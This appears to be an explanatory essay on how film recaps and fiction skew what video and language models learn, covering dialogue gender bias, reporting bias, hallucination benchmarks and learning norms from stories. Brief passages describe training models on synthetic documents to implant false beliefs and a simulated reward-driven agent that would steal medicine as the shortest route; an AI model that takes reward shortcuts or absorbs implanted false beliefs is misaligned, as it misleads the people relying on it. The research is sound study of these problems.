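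A second approach uses dialogue instead of plots to measure how closely a film industry associates certain jobs with men. For *Gender bias, social bias, and representation*, Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell (2021) collected English subtitles for 700 films from Bollywood, the Hindi film industry based in Mumbai, and 700 from Hollywood, with 100 films from each industry per decade from 1950 to 2020.

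They trained a program to represent every word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. For each occupation they calculated

*lean = average similarity to "he", "man" and "male" − average similarity to "she", "woman" and "female"*

They did this for twelve stereotypically male roles, such as captain, architect and boss, and twelve stereotypically female ones, such as nurse, librarian and nanny. The bias score is then

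*score = (average lean of the male list − average lean of the female list) ÷ standard deviation of the leans*

If the dialogue links both lists equally closely with men, the score is 0. A positive score means that it follows the stereotype. Khadilkar and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Industry | 1950–69 | 1970–99 | 2000–20 | Romance, since 1990 | Action, since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
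| Bollywood | 0.601 | 0.559 | 0.543 | 0.343 | 0.512 |
| Hollywood | 0.456 | 0.443 | 0.410 | 0.079 | 0.591 |

Both industries became slightly less stereotyped over time, but genre made a much bigger difference. Hollywood's score fell by 0.046 between the earliest and latest periods, while its action films scored 0.512 higher than its romances. Adding romances to a dataset might therefore reduce this bias more than leaving out old films. A set of 150 Oscar-nominated foreign films scored only 0.285, so the stereotype isn't equally strong everywhere.

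The researchers chose occupations that were already stereotyped, so the score shows only how closely films follow a familiar pattern. It would miss any link not on their list.

Their third approach was to train the language model BERT further on the subtitles and have it fill in blanks. For the sentence "A woman should be a ___ by occupation", the model trained on Bollywood films from 1950 to 1969 ranked "prostitute" and "servant" highest. The one trained on films since 2000 ranked "doctor" first, though "servant" and "maid" were still in its top five. The old films don't explain every unpleasant answer, because BERT produced "widow" and "slave" before it was trained on any of the subtitles.

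For the sentence "A beautiful woman should have ___ skin," the original BERT ranked "soft" first, but all four versions trained on old or new films from either industry ranked "fair" first. This is fairly direct evidence that film dialogue can change what a model associates with beauty, although it comes from only one sentence, and a different wording might produce different answers.

### Which countries the recaps cover

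The character counts above come from American films, and much of M-SyMoN does too. Sun and colleagues describe its recaps as mostly about Western films and shows. When they sorted the videos by country, they found that recap makers typically retell films from the United States or from countries where people speak the narrator's language.

| Language of the recap | Share about domestic films |
|---|---|
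| Chinese | 46.9% mainland China, plus 7.6% Hong Kong |
| Russian | 44.0% |
| Other non-English languages (average) | 20.4% |

The last row covers Spanish, French, Portuguese and Hindi. On average, about four in five recaps in these languages retell a story from somewhere else. In Portuguese, for example, 22.5% of the videos are about Brazilian films. A model that learns about weddings from Spanish-language recaps may often be learning about American weddings. Adding languages to a dataset therefore adds fewer cultures than it might seem.

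These percentages are uncertain because the team relied on ChatGPT to identify the films and their countries. If it sometimes mistook a little-known Brazilian film for a famous American one, the true share of Brazilian films would be higher. The team also labels the figures by country of release, which may differ from where the story takes place.

English accounts for about 45% of the clip and sentence pairs in the main training data, and Hindi for less than 6%. A model using all the languages together would therefore be trained on far more of what English-speaking recap makers like, unless the researchers gave the smaller languages extra weight.

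Themes differ between languages, but less than countries do. ChatGPT assigned the theme "isolation" to 2.7% of Russian recaps, compared with an average of 0.7% in the other languages. It assigned "identity" to 1.8% of Chinese recaps, compared with an average of 4.6% in the other languages. These differences could reflect national taste, but 2.7% of the 683 Russian videos is only about 18 recaps, which could all come from one or two channels.

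A country's own films can also misrepresent it. In the 700 Bollywood films that Khadilkar and colleagues studied, characters often mention Mumbai and Delhi but seldom mention India's northeastern states. The researchers first reported that five of these states are never mentioned, but later corrected this to three: Arunachal Pradesh, Meghalaya and Mizoram. A dataset builder who added hundreds of Bollywood films would get many more scenes from India but might still have nothing about Mizoram.

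### Groups that are rare, typecast or shown as they used to be

A skewed portrayal can have several causes, which may need different remedies. People with disabilities are rare in popular films, so a dataset builder could start by finding more films that include them. If a group appears often but nearly always in the same kind of role, adding similar films will not help. For example, if 20 of a dataset's 50 immigrant characters are criminals, adding 50 more from similar films would double the number of immigrants, but 40% of them would still be criminals. The builder would need to find stories in which immigrants do other things, or give those stories more weight in training.

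Checking only the overall mix of religions in films can miss bias in who holds which jobs. Khadilkar and colleagues used characters' surnames to estimate the mix of religions in Bollywood films, and found that it roughly matched the Indian census, with Muslims slightly below their share of the population. But many characters addressed as "doctor" had surnames associated with Brahmins, the highest Hindu caste.

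A portrayal may also have been accurate when the film was made. A 1955 film in which every surgeon is a man may describe the hospitals of its time quite well, and it misleads a model only if the model learns it as a description of the present. Dataset builders could use newer films, or include each film's year so that the model can learn that things have changed. Outdated portrayals are probably less of a problem for M-SyMoN, whose recaps mostly retell recent films, than for a collection that spans many decades.

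To tell an outdated portrayal from one that was always wrong, researchers need reference figures from the period of the film as well as from today. For example, Khadilkar and colleagues found that in Bollywood films from 1950 to 1969, 73.9% of the babies whose sex the dialogue revealed were boys, compared with 54.5% in films since 2000. The 2011 Indian census counted 914 girls for every 1,000 boys under the age of seven, so boys made up about 52% of young children, close to their share in the recent films. Boys have never been close to 74% of Indian children, so the older films reflect a preference for sons more than the families of their time. However, only about one film in ten included a birth, so each percentage is based on roughly 20 births. If four of the boys in the older films had been girls, most of the difference would disappear.

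## How skewed frequencies pass from training data into a model

The number of robberies in a dataset only partly determines what a model learns from them. The training objective, which is the score that training tries to improve, also matters. Most models that handle video and text are trained with next-token prediction, contrastive matching, or both. In next-token prediction, a model guesses how a text continues, and it is rewarded for reproducing the frequencies in its data. Contrastive matching trains a model to work out which clips and texts belong together. Those frequencies have little effect on this objective, although it can still teach a model misleading links between sights and words.

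### Predicting the next token

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, use the sentence "Call me Ishmael" to explain how language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Early models estimated how likely "me" is after "Call" by counting how often "me" came next in a collection of texts, rather than "you" or "the". Today's large language models use a neural network instead of a table of counts, so they can handle combinations of words that never occurred in training and take far more of the preceding text into account. They still estimate the probability of each possible next token.

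During training, the model incurs a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Suppose that a share *p* of the bank scenes in the training text continue with a robbery, and that the model gives robbery a probability of *q*. If we treat the robbery as a single token, the average penalty is

*penalty = −p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)*

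The average penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If 60% of the scenes continue with a robbery, a model that predicts 60% has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that predicts one in a million, the real-life rate in the earlier examples, has an average penalty of 8.29. Training therefore pushes the model away from the real-life rate and toward the frequency in its data.

Many video language models learn in the same way. *MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a network called CLIP turns video frames into lists of numbers, and another layer converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside words. The language model then learns to predict the words of the answer. CLIP itself is trained by contrastive matching, so such a model could pick up distortions from both contrastive matching and word prediction.

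### Matching clips with text

Models trained for the alignment task on M-SyMoN use contrastive matching, scoring true pairs of clip and text above mismatched ones. With unlimited data, and mismatched pairs drawn at random, the best possible score is, apart from a constant,

*score = ln(share of such clips that come with the text ÷ share of all clips that come with the text)*

This quantity is known as pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It measures how much more often a text accompanies one kind of clip than clips in general. Dividing by the text's overall frequency removes much of the information about how common the text is. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 clips show a bank, 120 of them with a text about a robbery and 80 with a text about ordinary banking, and that neither text occurs anywhere else. The robbery text accompanies 60% of bank clips and 1.2% of all clips, so its score before taking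 the logarithm is 60 ÷ 1.2, or 50. The score for ordinary banking is also 50, because that text accompanies 40% of bank clips and 0.8% of all clips. If only one of the 200 bank clips came with the robbery text, the score for robbery would still be 50.

An ideal contrastive model would therefore not learn how common bank robberies are, either from recaps, where they are common, or from real footage, where they are rare. Someone using it to choose between the two texts for an unclear picture of a bank would start from even odds.

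Skewed data can still distort what the model associates with a robbery. Suppose 50 of the bank clips show a man with a large bag, and 45 of those are paired with the robbery text. For these clips, the score before the logarithm is 75 for robbery and 12.5 for ordinary banking, even though nearly all men who carry large bags into banks in real life are customers. The model would make the same kind of mistake if almost every nurse in its clips were a woman.

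### Why the setting matters more than the total

A next-token model predicts what follows in a given context, so the total number of robberies in its data matters less than their share within each setting. In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 scenes from recaps, 200 are set in banks, and 120 of those are part of a robbery. Bank robberies make up 0.12% of all scenes, and the model could correctly learn that most scenes contain no robbery. But recaps include banks mostly when they matter to the plot, so the model would also learn that a scene set in a bank has a 60% chance of being part of a robbery.

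Adding 100,000 scenes of people cooking would halve robberies' share of all scenes to 0.06%, but 60% of bank scenes would still show a robbery. Adding 1,800 scenes of ordinary banking would lower that 60% to 6%.

The 60% is consistent with the earlier example, in which 20 of every 100 bank visits were robberies. If each robbery fills six scenes and each ordinary visit fills one, the 100 visits produce 120 robbery scenes and 80 ordinary ones, so 60% of the scenes show robberies. A model learns from scenes and sentences, so events with more screen time get more weight.

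*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes this mathematically. It splits a model's prior, meaning its expectations before it considers the evidence in a prompt, into the frequency of a topic and the frequency of each task given that topic. If we treat the bank as the topic and the robbery as the task, these are 0.2% and 60%, and their product is the overall 0.12%. When a prompt points to one answer but another is much more frequent in the training text, the model may choose the more frequent one. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) similarly reports that, in tests of whether one statement follows from another, models were right more often when the correct answer agreed with frequency patterns in language. Further training on such tasks made them depend on those patterns more.

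The most direct evidence for video comes from *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Charades, a dataset of everyday indoor activities, to calculate how often each action occurs with a given object, in a given scene, or just before or after another action. They then asked ten video language models about actions that a clip did not show. They phrased each question both positively and negatively ("Does the video show…?" and "Does the video show no one…?"), so a model that always said yes would score 50%. For one model, Qwen3-VL, they also sorted the absent actions by how often they normally occur in that context.

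| Context | Accuracy, least frequent actions | Accuracy, most frequent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 57.3% | 22.9% |
| Scene | 66.2% | 48.6% |
| Neighboring action | 40.8% | 18.4% |

The more often an action occurred in a given context in Charades, the more likely Qwen3-VL was to report it in that context when it was absent. We would expect this if conditional frequencies shape a model's answers. But Chen and colleagues took the frequencies from Charades, not from Qwen3-VL's training data, so they can't show that the training data caused the errors.

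Chen and colleagues also found that, among the actions that are frequent in a context, the model was better at rejecting those specific to that context. With objects, its accuracy was 67.3% for the most specific actions and 30.3% for the least specific ones, such as picking something up. They suggest that a model needs stronger visual confirmation before it reports a specific action. Robbery is quite specific to banks, so a model might falsely report fewer robberies than the 60% implies, but nobody appears to have tested this with crimes.

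Models also fill in expected endings. Chen and colleagues cut videos of dives before the diver reached the water and asked Qwen3-VL whether the clips showed the diver going in. Its accuracy was 80.4% when a clip stopped a tenth of the way through the dive, but only 5.9% when it stopped halfway. A model that has learned from hundreds of heists might similarly report a robbery after seeing only a masked man at the door.

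Such errors may also have causes other than frequency. Bae and colleagues found that existing models identified a library as a boxing ring when people were boxing in it, and detected skiing on an empty snowy mountain. They attribute this partly to the models mixing information about places and movements internally. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026) points out that the evidence for an action may be brief and spread over several frames, so a model can recognize a scene correctly and still describe an action that the video doesn't support.

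A preference for coherent stories can have a similar effect. In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) inserted unrelated clips into 1,000 videos, and most models invented events or left out real ones when describing the edited videos. The models relied more on a coherent storyline when they received fewer frames. A model might therefore invent a link between two scenes even if it had learned exactly how often every event happens.

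### What language models learned from skewed text

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) asked whether language models inherit the skew that Gordon and Van Durme had found in text. They used American statistics to estimate how many times an average person does or experiences about twenty things in a lifetime, from blinking to being murdered. They compared these estimates with Google's text counts and with the scores that three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, gave to words that could complete phrases such as "The person is".

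They summarized the differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of shares is from another:

*KL divergence = sum over all actions of P × ln(P ÷ Q)*

Here *P* is an action's share in real life and *Q* is its share according to the text counts or a model. The result is 0 if the two sets of shares match and grows as they differ more. By this measure, all three models were further from real life than the text counts were. The result was 2.94 for the text counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

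The figures for individual actions are more informative. In the table, the real-life shares of dying, arrest and murder are all below 0.0000001%.

| Action | Real life | Text counts | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 52.6% | 9.2% | 17.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Breathing | 24.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Dying | ~0% | 15.5% | 3.7% | 16.6% | 1.4% |
| Being arrested | ~0% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
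| Being murdered | ~0% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

RoBERTa, BERT and GPT-2 all greatly overestimate dying, arrest and murder compared with real life. Shwartz and Choi also conclude that the models exaggerate rare events more than their training text does, which would be bias amplification. Their figures only partly support this, since RoBERTa's estimates exceed the text counts for all three events, BERT's only for murder, and GPT-2's for none. The text counts are also Google's, not counts of the models' own training data. BERT, for example, learned from Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels, according to Roland and So.

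The KL divergence barely reflects errors on dramatic events here, because it weights each action by its real-life share. Thinking, breathing and blinking make up 89% of the total, so a model could overestimate the frequency of murder a thousandfold with little effect on the result. BERT's estimates for all three of these actions are closer to real life than the text counts are, which is hard to reconcile with its worse overall score.

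A high score for "murdered" shows that the model expects the word after "The person is". It isn't quite an estimate of how many people are murdered, because people seldom write down ordinary facts such as "The person is breathing". Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that such scores are not frequencies, but note that researchers often use them as a stand-in for plausibility.

In another test, models continued short stories. After a man turned on a faucet, some continuations described running water, but one version of GPT-2 wrote that a fire broke out and another that the man's blood sprayed everywhere. After a man received a parking ticket, both versions sometimes wrote that he was arrested. Many other continuations were ordinary, but these few show that a model can turn an everyday situation into a dramatic one without any mention of a film.

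### Impossible events and unlikely ones

A model that expects too many arrests may still know a lot about which events are plausible. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of knowledge in *Event knowledge in large language models*, using pairs of sentences that differ in plausibility. In some pairs, the less plausible event is impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher" instead of "The teacher bought the laptop"). In others, it is only unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny" instead of "The nanny tutored the boy"). A model passes if it gives the more plausible sentence a higher probability, and random guessing would be right half the time.

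| Less plausible event | Five language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly impossible | 93–98% | 100% |
| Unlikely | 74–84% | 95% |

Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored below humans. The models' probabilities also depended heavily on which words a sentence contained. A model that gave one version of a sentence a high probability usually gave the reversed version a high one too, but people's ratings did not show this pattern.

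A bank robbery is unlikely but possible, the kind of event that these models judged less well. But the test concerns who does what to whom, and a model could pass it without having learned how common robberies are. The probability a model assigns to a sentence may also understate what the model has learned. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that language models' internal representations reflect human judgments of how plausible events are.

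### Whether larger models correct the skew

The models that Shwartz and Choi tested were much smaller than current ones. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested whether increasing model size reduces reporting bias, using the colors of 521 objects. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" because they rarely mention a color that readers already expect. The team asked models to complete sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the answers with human judgments.

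Choosing the color that books mention most often with an object was right 36.3% of the time, and RoBERTa was right 37.6% of the time. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 64.9% when the prompt included five worked examples. For objects with only one typical color, the largest GPT-3 model scored 82.3%, compared with 43.9% for the book counts. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its answers resembled human judgments more and the book counts slightly less. But the largest PaLM scored only 42.6% on the full set of objects without worked examples, so much of what it had learned showed only when the prompt included them.

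This is good evidence that a model can learn something people rarely state. The researchers count short combinations of words, but a large model can also use longer passages, or the fact that people write "most" before the typical color. Liu and colleagues warn that it is too early to generalize from color to all visual reasoning.

Images can also reduce the problem with color. For objects with one typical color, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, compared the color recorded most often with people's judgments. The two matched for 35.5% of the objects when the colors came from Wikipedia text, and for 80.2% when they came from annotators' descriptions of images. Models that learned from both images and text did better than text-only models, though they still showed reporting bias. Larger models did no better in this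 study, but even the largest was far smaller than the largest ones that Liu and colleagues tested.

This advantage doesn't carry over to dramatic events. A photograph of a banana shows that it is yellow even if the caption doesn't mention the color. But a film that skips a hundred uneventful bank visits contains no images of them, so adding the pictures to the narrator's text can't restore the missing visits.

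More data of the same kind may not help either. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied four skills that need information people tend to leave out of image captions: judging positions, counting, recognizing what is absent, and telling before from after. They searched captions for relevant phrases and checked samples by hand to estimate how often the captions actually describe these things. They also tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open model trained by contrastive matching, that differed in size and amount of training data. The table compares a small version with a much larger one.

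| Skill | Estimated share of captions | Small model | Larger model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 30.6% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 43.4% | 60.0% | 11.1% |
| Absence | 0.1% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 25.0% |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% |

Only counting, the skill that captions mention most, improved much with scale. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help, presumably because people leave out the same things in every language. Some commercial models did far better. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 97.6% on position and 97.0% on before and after, but its training data is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of this comes from size and how much from better data. In a small experiment, Kamath and colleagues trained an open model further on about 26,000 examples. When 39% of the examples involved counting, its counting score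 rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With the same number of examples but only 6.9% involving counting, it reached 50.7%.

The two studies are compatible. A larger model can make better use of indirect evidence, but only if its training data contains some. A general language model's training data probably includes crime statistics and news stories about a town's first bank robbery in twenty years, so a large model may well estimate correctly that robberies are rare. A million more plot recaps would add hardly any such evidence. Neither study measured models' estimates of how often events happen, so this is an inference from their results on colors and captions.

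### Whether models keep fiction and life apart

The best reason to doubt that recaps will mislead a model is that it can learn to recognize fiction. It could then predict a robbery in a film's bank scene and an ordinary deposit in a real bank, and both estimates would be correct.

Next-token prediction rewards a model for telling fiction apart from everyday life. In another invented example, a model learns from 1,000 bank scenes. Recaps supply 200 scenes, including 120 robberies, and everyday footage supplies the other 800, with no robberies. A model that can't tell the two sources apart does best by giving robbery a 12% probability in every scene, for an average penalty of 0.37. A model that can tell them apart gives robbery a 60% probability in recaps and almost 0% in everyday footage, which lowers the average penalty to 0.13. The model can learn to separate the two without being told to,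 provided that it can detect the difference and its data contains both.

Language models separate real things from fictional ones fairly well. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, whether various things were real or fictional. Their score was the average probability of "real" that the model gave to real things minus the average it gave to fictional things, such as Hogwarts. A score of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean that the model couldn't tell them apart. The score stayed high even after they trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the false fact it assumed.

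Models can also keep track of what is true within a single text. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." The models answered "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the world. The researchers traced this to a mechanism that selects whose version of the world a question is about, and they say a companion paper finds the same arrangement for fiction. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model's internal representations of what is factual hardly changed after a story about a civilization inside the sun, one of two science fiction stories tested. They changed much more after conversations in which the model had played a role.

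These experiments show how models handle fiction in a prompt when the text makes clear that it is fiction. Training changes the model itself and can damage its ability to separate fiction from fact. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on artificial documents, such as news articles and evaluation reports, that describe invented things as real. The model then gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, although the documents were not about him. When the team put a special tag at the start of every document, the average chance the model gave well-known fictional things of being real was about half as high.

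The damage also depended on the stage of training. When Nutter and colleagues trained a version of the model from before its training as an assistant, then transferred the changes to the finished model, the finished model assigned a 25% probability to Harry Potter being real. Adapting a finished model to recaps might therefore do more harm than mixing the same recaps into a model's original training data. But the documents in this test imitated factual writing, whereas recaps usually name a film in their titles. Nobody appears to have run the same test with recaps or films.

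Recognizing fiction is only part of the task, because much of what fiction shows is true. A model can reasonably learn from heist films that banks have counters and vaults and that people run when they hear shots, but it shouldn't learn from them how often robberies happen. Labeling a video "film" doesn't identify which of these lessons apply to real life. Roland and So compared a version of BERT trained only on Wikipedia with one also trained on novels, and found that the novels had a significant effect on how the model generates characters. They did not test its expectations about events, but the result suggests that a model uses what it learns from fiction quite widely.

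The separation should work best when a large model has been trained on plenty of ordinary footage and factual text as well as films, and when the clip contains signs of its source, such as opening credits, a familiar actor or a narrator who names the film. The user's question also matters. "What usually happens in a bank?" is clearly about real life, while "What happens next?" could be about real life or the film.

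A model is more likely to mistake fiction for reality when these clues are missing. M-SyMoN's clips last about 2.4 seconds, and many must show nothing that distinguishes an actor at a bank counter from a customer. A recap narrator describes a man walking into a bank and pulling out a gun in much the same words as a witness would. Surveillance footage could cause the opposite problem. Films often imitate it, so a model might treat a real recording as a scene from a thriller.

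The clearest concern is a small model trained only on recaps. Even if it recognized every clip as fiction, it could estimate what happens in a bank only from films. Adding news and popular online videos would give it something to compare with, but the people who make and share those also prefer unusual events. A model could therefore separate fiction from fact perfectly and still expect too many robberies in real life.

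## Whether a model takes what is frequent for what is acceptable

A model that expects too many bank robberies might also come to treat robbery as acceptable, which is one way to read Sun and colleagues' warning. It would have to get there in three steps:

1. Robberies are frequent in the training data.
2. The model infers that they are common in real life.
3. The model infers that people find them acceptable.

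The first step is very likely true of film recaps. The second can happen, though a large model also trained on plenty of factual text may avoid it. These two steps together produce only a mistaken descriptive norm, which is a belief about what people do. The third step adds a mistaken injunctive norm, which is a belief about what people approve of. Nobody appears to have tested the third step on a model trained on recaps.

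A model can reasonably treat frequency as a clue to approval when it has no other, because people accept most of what they see others do every day, such as paying for groceries or talking on a bus. But stories about robbery usually contain other clues about whether it is acceptable.

Suppose a set of recaps describes 120 robberies, and somebody judges the robber in 30 of them, with condemnation in 27 and admiration in 3. A model trained to predict the words in these recaps would learn that 90% of judgements on robbers are condemnations. It would learn the same percentage from ten times as many robberies with the same mix of judgements. A dataset can therefore greatly exaggerate the number of robberies without making robbery look more acceptable. The greater danger is a dataset in which hardly anyone judges the robbers, or most of the judgements are admiring.

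### How stories signal approval

The most obvious clue to whether a film presents robbery as acceptable is what happens to the robbers. In *Heat*, most of the crew die, while in *Ocean's Eleven* the thieves walk away with the money and the audience is glad. The two films add similar amounts of crime to a dataset but suggest different lessons. Even an arrest is ambiguous, because it could mean that robbery is wrong or only that the robbers planned badly.

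A model can learn from an ending only if it connects the ending with the crime. M-SyMoN's clips last only a few seconds, and a film may show the arrest an hour after the robbery. Training that matches single clips to single sentences does little to teach a model to link the two. A language model that processes the whole narration is more likely to connect them.

Narrators may not help a model much in distinguishing what is frequent from what is acceptable. They spend a lot of time on what characters want, and a narrator explaining how a crew plans to open a vault can easily present the theft as a problem to solve without saying whether it is wrong.

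Characters' emotions are often more informative than how frequently a behavior appears. Schaumberg and Skowronek (2022), in *Shame Broadcasts Social Norms*, ran five main studies in which they varied the emotion a person showed about a behavior. Observers who learned that the person felt ashamed concluded that the person's group considered the behavior inappropriate, and they adjusted their own behavior to fit. An observer can therefore learn from one ashamed thief that the group disapproves of theft, which can't be learned from a count of thefts.

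Films contain a lot of evidence about which behavior people approve or disapprove of. *Social Norms in Cinema* (Rai, Zaveri and colleagues, 2025) searched the English subtitles of 2,697 Hollywood and 2,738 Bollywood films released since 1990 for words such as "ashamed" and "proud", then used GPT-4 to identify who felt the emotion, or who was its target, and why. This produced 10,445 reasons, each of which implies a social expectation. In one Hollywood line, a character accuses someone of stealing from his own people and asks whether he has no shame. A model trained on that line would get both an example of theft and a condemnation of it.

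Shame came up about four and a half times as often in the Bollywood films as in the Hollywood ones. It was more often about sexual behavior and gender roles in Bollywood, and about poverty, incompetence or avoiding responsibility in Hollywood. Two volunteers checked 100 dialogues from each industry and found that GPT-4 had given the wrong reason for the shame in 11% of the Bollywood cases and 2% of the Hollywood ones.

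In both industries, women received a larger proportion of shame than men did. The figures below come from the researchers' counts of the dialogues in which GPT-4 could identify the person's gender.

| Industry | Women: shame as a share of shame and pride | Men: shame as a share of shame and pride |
|---|---|---|
| Hollywood | 51% | 43% |
| Bollywood | 79% | 68% |

A model could learn from films that theft is shameful and also that women have more to be ashamed of. In Bollywood films, the reasons for shame included giving birth to a girl. A film may include such a norm in order to criticize it. In one dialogue, a father would rather see his daughters dead than beg other families to marry them, and another character refuses to let him commit the sin. A search for the word "ashamed" finds the father's norm, although the film may side with the character who objects.

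Unspoken disapproval is harder to find. Rai and colleagues also used GPT-4 to look for implicit shame in 100 Bollywood dialogues. It flagged 20 cases, but both human annotators agreed with only 4. The researchers warn that films exaggerate things such as weddings and crime, and that norms learned from films could bias language models.

Researchers can study such signals separately by keeping an event the same and changing how others respond. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) does this with 30 short stories, which also exist as four-panel comic strips. In some versions a character follows a norm and may be praised, while in others the character breaks it and may be gently advised or scolded.

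### The case for learning norms from stories

Some researchers consider fiction a good way to teach AI systems how to behave. The best-known proposal is Riedl and Harrison's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016). According to a Georgia Tech press release of the same title (2016), they wanted a substitute for the "user manual" that humanity lacks. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) explains that nobody could write down every social rule, but a culture's fiction already shows its protagonists following those rules, whether eating in a restaurant or saving the world.

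The standard example is a trip to the pharmacy. In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) built a small simulated town with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. An agent, here a program that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, had to bring medicine home. Stealing it takes the fewest steps, so an agent rewarded only for getting the strong medicine would tend to steal.

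To prevent this, the researchers drew up a plot graph, a diagram of which events can happen and in what order. Theirs allowed 213 different stories, in all of which the character pays for the medicine. The agent earned points whenever it moved one of these stories forward:

*reward for an event = 10 × share of the stories that contain the event*

The agent lost one point for any other step. After 200,000 practice runs, it got a prescription, withdrew money and bought the strong medicine. If neither the clinic nor the doctor gave it a prescription, it bought a weaker medicine instead.

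This formula turns frequency into value, which is the danger described in the warning about bank robberies. An event that appears in every story is worth 10 points, and one that appears in a fifth of them is worth 2. This was harmless here because the researchers had allowed only acceptable stories. The agent also learned nothing about theft in particular, since it lost one point for stealing, the same as for a step in the wrong direction.

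In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), radio host Ira Flatow objected that anyone who learned from television would think life was all shooting and cops and robbers. Riedl answered that machine learning picks out whatever occurs most often, and that this tends to be what a society cherishes, since stories with antiheroes are still a small minority. He added that villains usually get what they deserve, so a system could learn that some behavior leads to bad outcomes.

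Riedl's first answer, like the warning, assumes that a model treats frequent behavior as approved, but it expects a good result. This is fairly convincing for background behavior. Even in a thriller, characters greet each other, knock on doors and pay for their coffee far more often than they rob banks. But plot summaries leave most of this out, so the argument is weaker for them than for full films. The second answer depends on outcomes instead of frequency, and it works as long as most criminals in the data fail.

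Riedl himself acknowledges the problem of reporting bias in his position paper, also using a bank robbery as his example. A system that learned from news stories about robberies would miss what most robberies have in common. He adds that listeners can infer from an unexpected event that the opposite is normal. To make that inference from a news report of a robbery, a model would have to consider why people tell stories as well as what happens in them.

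### How the choice of stories decides the result

Harrison and Riedl's next experiment shows how much depends on the stories. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) used 60 stories in which online workers described how they thought a bank robbery would go. In a typical story, John shows the teller, Sally, his gun and leaves with the money, and the police then catch him. Much as in the pharmacy experiment, a system called Quixote turned the stories into rewards and used those rewards to train simulated characters.

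Without the stories, the characters behaved strangely. When the only reward was for reaching an ending, the police arrested John before he had taken anything. When the reward was for John leaving with the money, he emptied the cash register without dealing with anyone. When the researchers used the stories and matched their events to the program's actions by hand, the characters acted out a robbery as the workers had described it.

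The experiment aimed to make believable characters for games, not to teach the program that robbery is right, and it succeeded. But the method that had taught one agent to pay for its medicine taught another to rob a bank. In the radio interview, Riedl described much gentler stories in which John walks to the bank and waits in line for the teller. He had noticed that people who tell such simple stories tend to describe what *should* happen. The workers in the robbery experiment had different instructions, so they described what happens in a robbery.

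The original stories in this experiment included arrests, but an automatic step in preparing the data removed them. When software matched the story events to the program's actions, a strict setting found no match for anything the police did. The trained characters then carried out a robbery with no police in it. Cutting a recap into short clips could likewise separate a crime from its punishment.

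If the choice of stories matters this much, one solution is to use stories written to teach good behavior. In *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly, so every panel is already labeled as good or bad behavior. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They then trained several models on half the sentences to tell the two kinds of behavior apart.

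Frequency can't mislead a model much in the comic strip Goofus and Gallant, because Goofus misbehaves about as often as Gallant behaves well. Each sentence is labeled by which character acts, not by how common the action is. The best model, a version of BERT, labeled 90.8% of the unseen sentences correctly, compared with 81.8% for a group of 20 people. It may have scored higher partly because it had learned the strip's style.

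The team then tested the models, without further training, on two sets of plot events. One came from *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and the other from fan-written summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars*. The second column below, calculated from the scores the team reports, shows the score a program would get by always giving the more common answer.

| Sentences | Always the more common answer | BERT, trained on the comics | XLNet, trained on the comics | Best model after training on these plots too |
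|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | about 51% | 90.8% | 84.6% | |
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% | 54.3% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | about 63% | 65.0% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

Frazier and colleagues regard these results as evidence that the norms carry over to other stories. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because BERT did no better on *Plotto* than a program that always gave the same answer. BERT's answers did correlate with the correct ones, so it had learned something useful, but not enough to judge adult plots reliably. The models improved greatly once they had some labeled examples from the new plots.

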